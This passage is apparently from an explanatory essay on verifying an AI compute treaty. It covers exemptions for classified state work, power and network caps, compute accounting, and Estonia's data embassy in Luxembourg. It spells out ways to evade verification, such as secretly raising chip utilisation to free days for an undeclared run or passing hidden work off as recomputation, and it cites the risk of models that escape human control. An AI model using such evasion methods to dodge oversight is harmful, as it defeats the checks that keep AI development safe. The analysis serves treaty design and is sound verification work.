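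Limiting the power supply reveals even less. At about a kilowatt each, 3,000 H100s would need three megawatts. A circuit breaker set at that level would stop the ministry from running many more chips, but unlike a meter it would keep no record of when the machines were busy. The same limit would also allow more computing as chips became more efficient. If a new chip did five times the work for twice the power, it would allow 2.5 times as much. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and backup generators. Baker and colleagues suggest checking for these by comparing the power supply with the cooling equipment and the heat leaving the building.

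Slow network links could keep several exempt areas from being used as a single system. Sending a one-terabyte model takes about two hours at a gigabit a second, but 93 days at a megabit a second. A ministry might accept this, since the most secret systems often have no outside connection. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying disks between sites.

Links inside the area are a harder problem. If slow connections divided the chips into groups of 128, one group would need more than six years to reach 10<sup>25</sup> with older chips, or 15 months with newer ones. But Scher and Thiergart say the limits might rule out AI services that handle images or video, and that inspectors would have to go inside to check the cables. Sealed containers could solve the inspection problem, because both sides would examine the wiring before any secret work began.

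An agreement could also cap the total size of all exempt areas, but a percentage would be a poor way to set the cap. If 20 per cent of a country's hardware goes unseen, Harack and colleagues say, how much a verifier should worry depends on the political reasons for the agreement. It also depends heavily on the size of the country's stock. A fifth of the imaginary facility's hardware is 4,000 older chips, which would reach 10<sup>25</sup> in 72 days. If a country had a million such chips, a fifth of them could do it in a day and a half.

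An absolute cap avoids this difficulty. If all of a country's exempt areas together must take at least a year to reach 10<sup>25</sup>, it could exempt about 800 older chips or 160 newer ones. That might be enough for some military analysis, but it is far less than a nuclear weapons laboratory uses. The draft treaty is stricter. It exempts only clusters below 16 H100s, and only if their owners don't connect them, move them to avoid monitoring or use them for forbidden training.

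Finally, a national inspector with a security clearance could enter the area and certify compliance with the rule. This might satisfy a parliament that distrusted its own defence ministry, but a rival government would have much less reason to believe the certificate. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement. The certificate would still have some value, because a false one would require another official to lie. Sealed test equipment could make the certificate more convincing if the ministry let both governments examine the equipment before the inspector took it in.

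None of these limits does much to enforce a rule against running unapproved models, which may need only one server.

### Accounting for the rest of the building

If the classified block is exempt, inspectors still have to check the other 17,000 accelerators by compute accounting. The declared jobs must account for enough of the chips' capacity that the unexplained chip time is too little for a violation.

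Baker and colleagues describe several ways to check for undeclared work. Inspectors could count the hours each chip was active, then subtract the hours the declared jobs should have taken if they ran efficiently. They could instead estimate the number of operations from power use and compare it with the number the jobs required. Or they could check whether each chip's power use and data traffic over time fit its declared job.

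The main difficulty is utilisation, which varies from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the job, the hardware and the programmers' skill. Suppose the AI developer declares a training run that would occupy its 10,000 older chips for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation. If its engineers secretly reach 50 per cent, they finish in 24 days and can use the other six for an undeclared run of about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, well over the draft treaty's limit.

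Inspectors could prevent this by assuming 50 per cent from the start, but then an honest developer that managed only 40 per cent would have six days it couldn't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such developers to run their jobs more efficiently, perhaps with compensation. Training also repeats some calculations to save memory, so even an honest developer's chips may perform more operations than the job requires. A cheat could try to pass off hidden work as this repetition.

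The calculations are less certain when AI chips share a power supply with other equipment, because inspectors have to estimate the other equipment's share and subtract it. Suppose a building draws 20 megawatts and ordinary processors use half of it. A 5 per cent error in estimating the processors' use would be 500 kilowatts, enough to run about 500 H100s, which could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 58 days.

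Measuring each AI chip separately would remove most of this error, but fitting the sensors might require altering the servers. Giving AI and non-AI machines separate power supplies would be a cheaper improvement. Where an operator can do this, it is a good reason to divide a building even if nothing in it is secret.

The exempt block also has to appear in the accounts, as 3,000 chips whose work nobody has explained. If the agreement allows a certain amount of unexplained computing, the exemption may use up the whole allowance, and inspectors would then have to account for nearly all of the other tenants' work.

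### Should state work be exempt?

The main argument for exempting state work is that governments may not agree to inspections otherwise. The United States excluded national-security activities when it accepted nuclear inspections, and the EU's AI Act leaves out purely military systems. If governments insist on a similar exemption for computing, the realistic choice may be between inspecting most accelerators and inspecting none.

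Harack and colleagues suggest allowing each state a limited number of sites or jobs exempt from inspection at first, then tightening the limits over time. Other countries could learn things from the number of exemptions a government requested, such as roughly what share of its computing went to military AI. A government might dislike revealing that, but an inspection would reveal much more.

The argument against exempting sensitive work is that the agreement may then leave out the most worrying uses. A defence ministry has money, classified data and staff who can be imprisoned for revealing secrets. If only its computers were exempt, they would be the natural place for a forbidden run, and an AI company could carry one out there under a government contract. According to the draft treaty's explanatory text, large secret state AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but governments may build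 them as they recognise what AI means for their power.

Whether sensitive work can be exempted depends largely on the rule's purpose. Exempting a weapons laboratory would barely weaken a rule that protects customers from unsafe chatbots. But it would undermine a rule meant to stop anyone from creating a model that could escape human control, because such a model is just as dangerous in a government building.

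Harack and colleagues describe a compromise that would restrict developing models more than running them. Armed forces could run models in sealed containers at secret locations, but all major development would take place in large data centres that everyone knew about. If a country abandoned the agreement, its rivals could threaten its development sites, but many of its military systems would probably survive an attack, which would reduce the temptation to strike first.

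This makes sense if both sides believe that only developing new models can shift the balance of power between them. It is less reassuring if existing models can cause serious damage or do much of the research needed to build better ones. The draft treaty focuses on training, but its explanatory text says that governments would then have to control inference too.

A reasonable compromise is to leave the ministry's work uninspected but restrict the size of the area where it happens. The ministry would accept a door count and a cap on the area's power supply. This would work well with a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, but a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> would require an area so small that many governments would probably refuse.

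### Data embassies

A few states already keep computers abroad in places that the host country's officials may not enter. Estonia stores backups of important records in Luxembourg, in what it calls a data embassy. e-Estonia (2020) lists ten datasets held there, including the population, business and land registers. *E-embassies in Luxembourg* (luxembourg.public.lu) says that Monaco opened a similar site there in July 2021.

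Despite the name, the Estonian site is not legally an embassy. The explanation for Luxembourg's parliament in the Chambre des Députés' *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (2017) states that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply. According to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Estonia wanted a separate treaty because it was unclear whether a host country would treat servers like a consulate, and Estonia did not want to be the first to test this in court.

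Under the treaty, Luxembourg's officials cannot enter the premises without Estonia's approval, except in a fire or similar emergency, and they cannot search or seize the equipment or the data. Estonia may use encryption, and Luxembourg may not restrict the site's communications. In return, Estonia may not use the premises in ways incompatible with the agreement's purpose.

Backups of a land register pose no AI risk, but if 3,000 accelerators were held under the same terms, the host could not inspect them. Some outside limits would fit the treaty fairly well. Luxembourg provides the premises, and the two governments have to agree on the equipment, so they could also agree to cap the number of chips and the power supply. A slow network link, however, would conflict with the ban on restricting communications.

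The treaty's remedies would be far too slow for AI. Disputes go to three arbitrators, and if one side doesn't appoint its arbitrator, the other must wait until three months after the dispute was filed to ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. The 3,000 older chips could almost reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in that time. Luxembourg could end the agreement instead, but only with 24 months' notice, long enough for seven runs of that size. A data embassy for accelerators would need a faster remedy, such as a right for the host to cut the power during a dispute.
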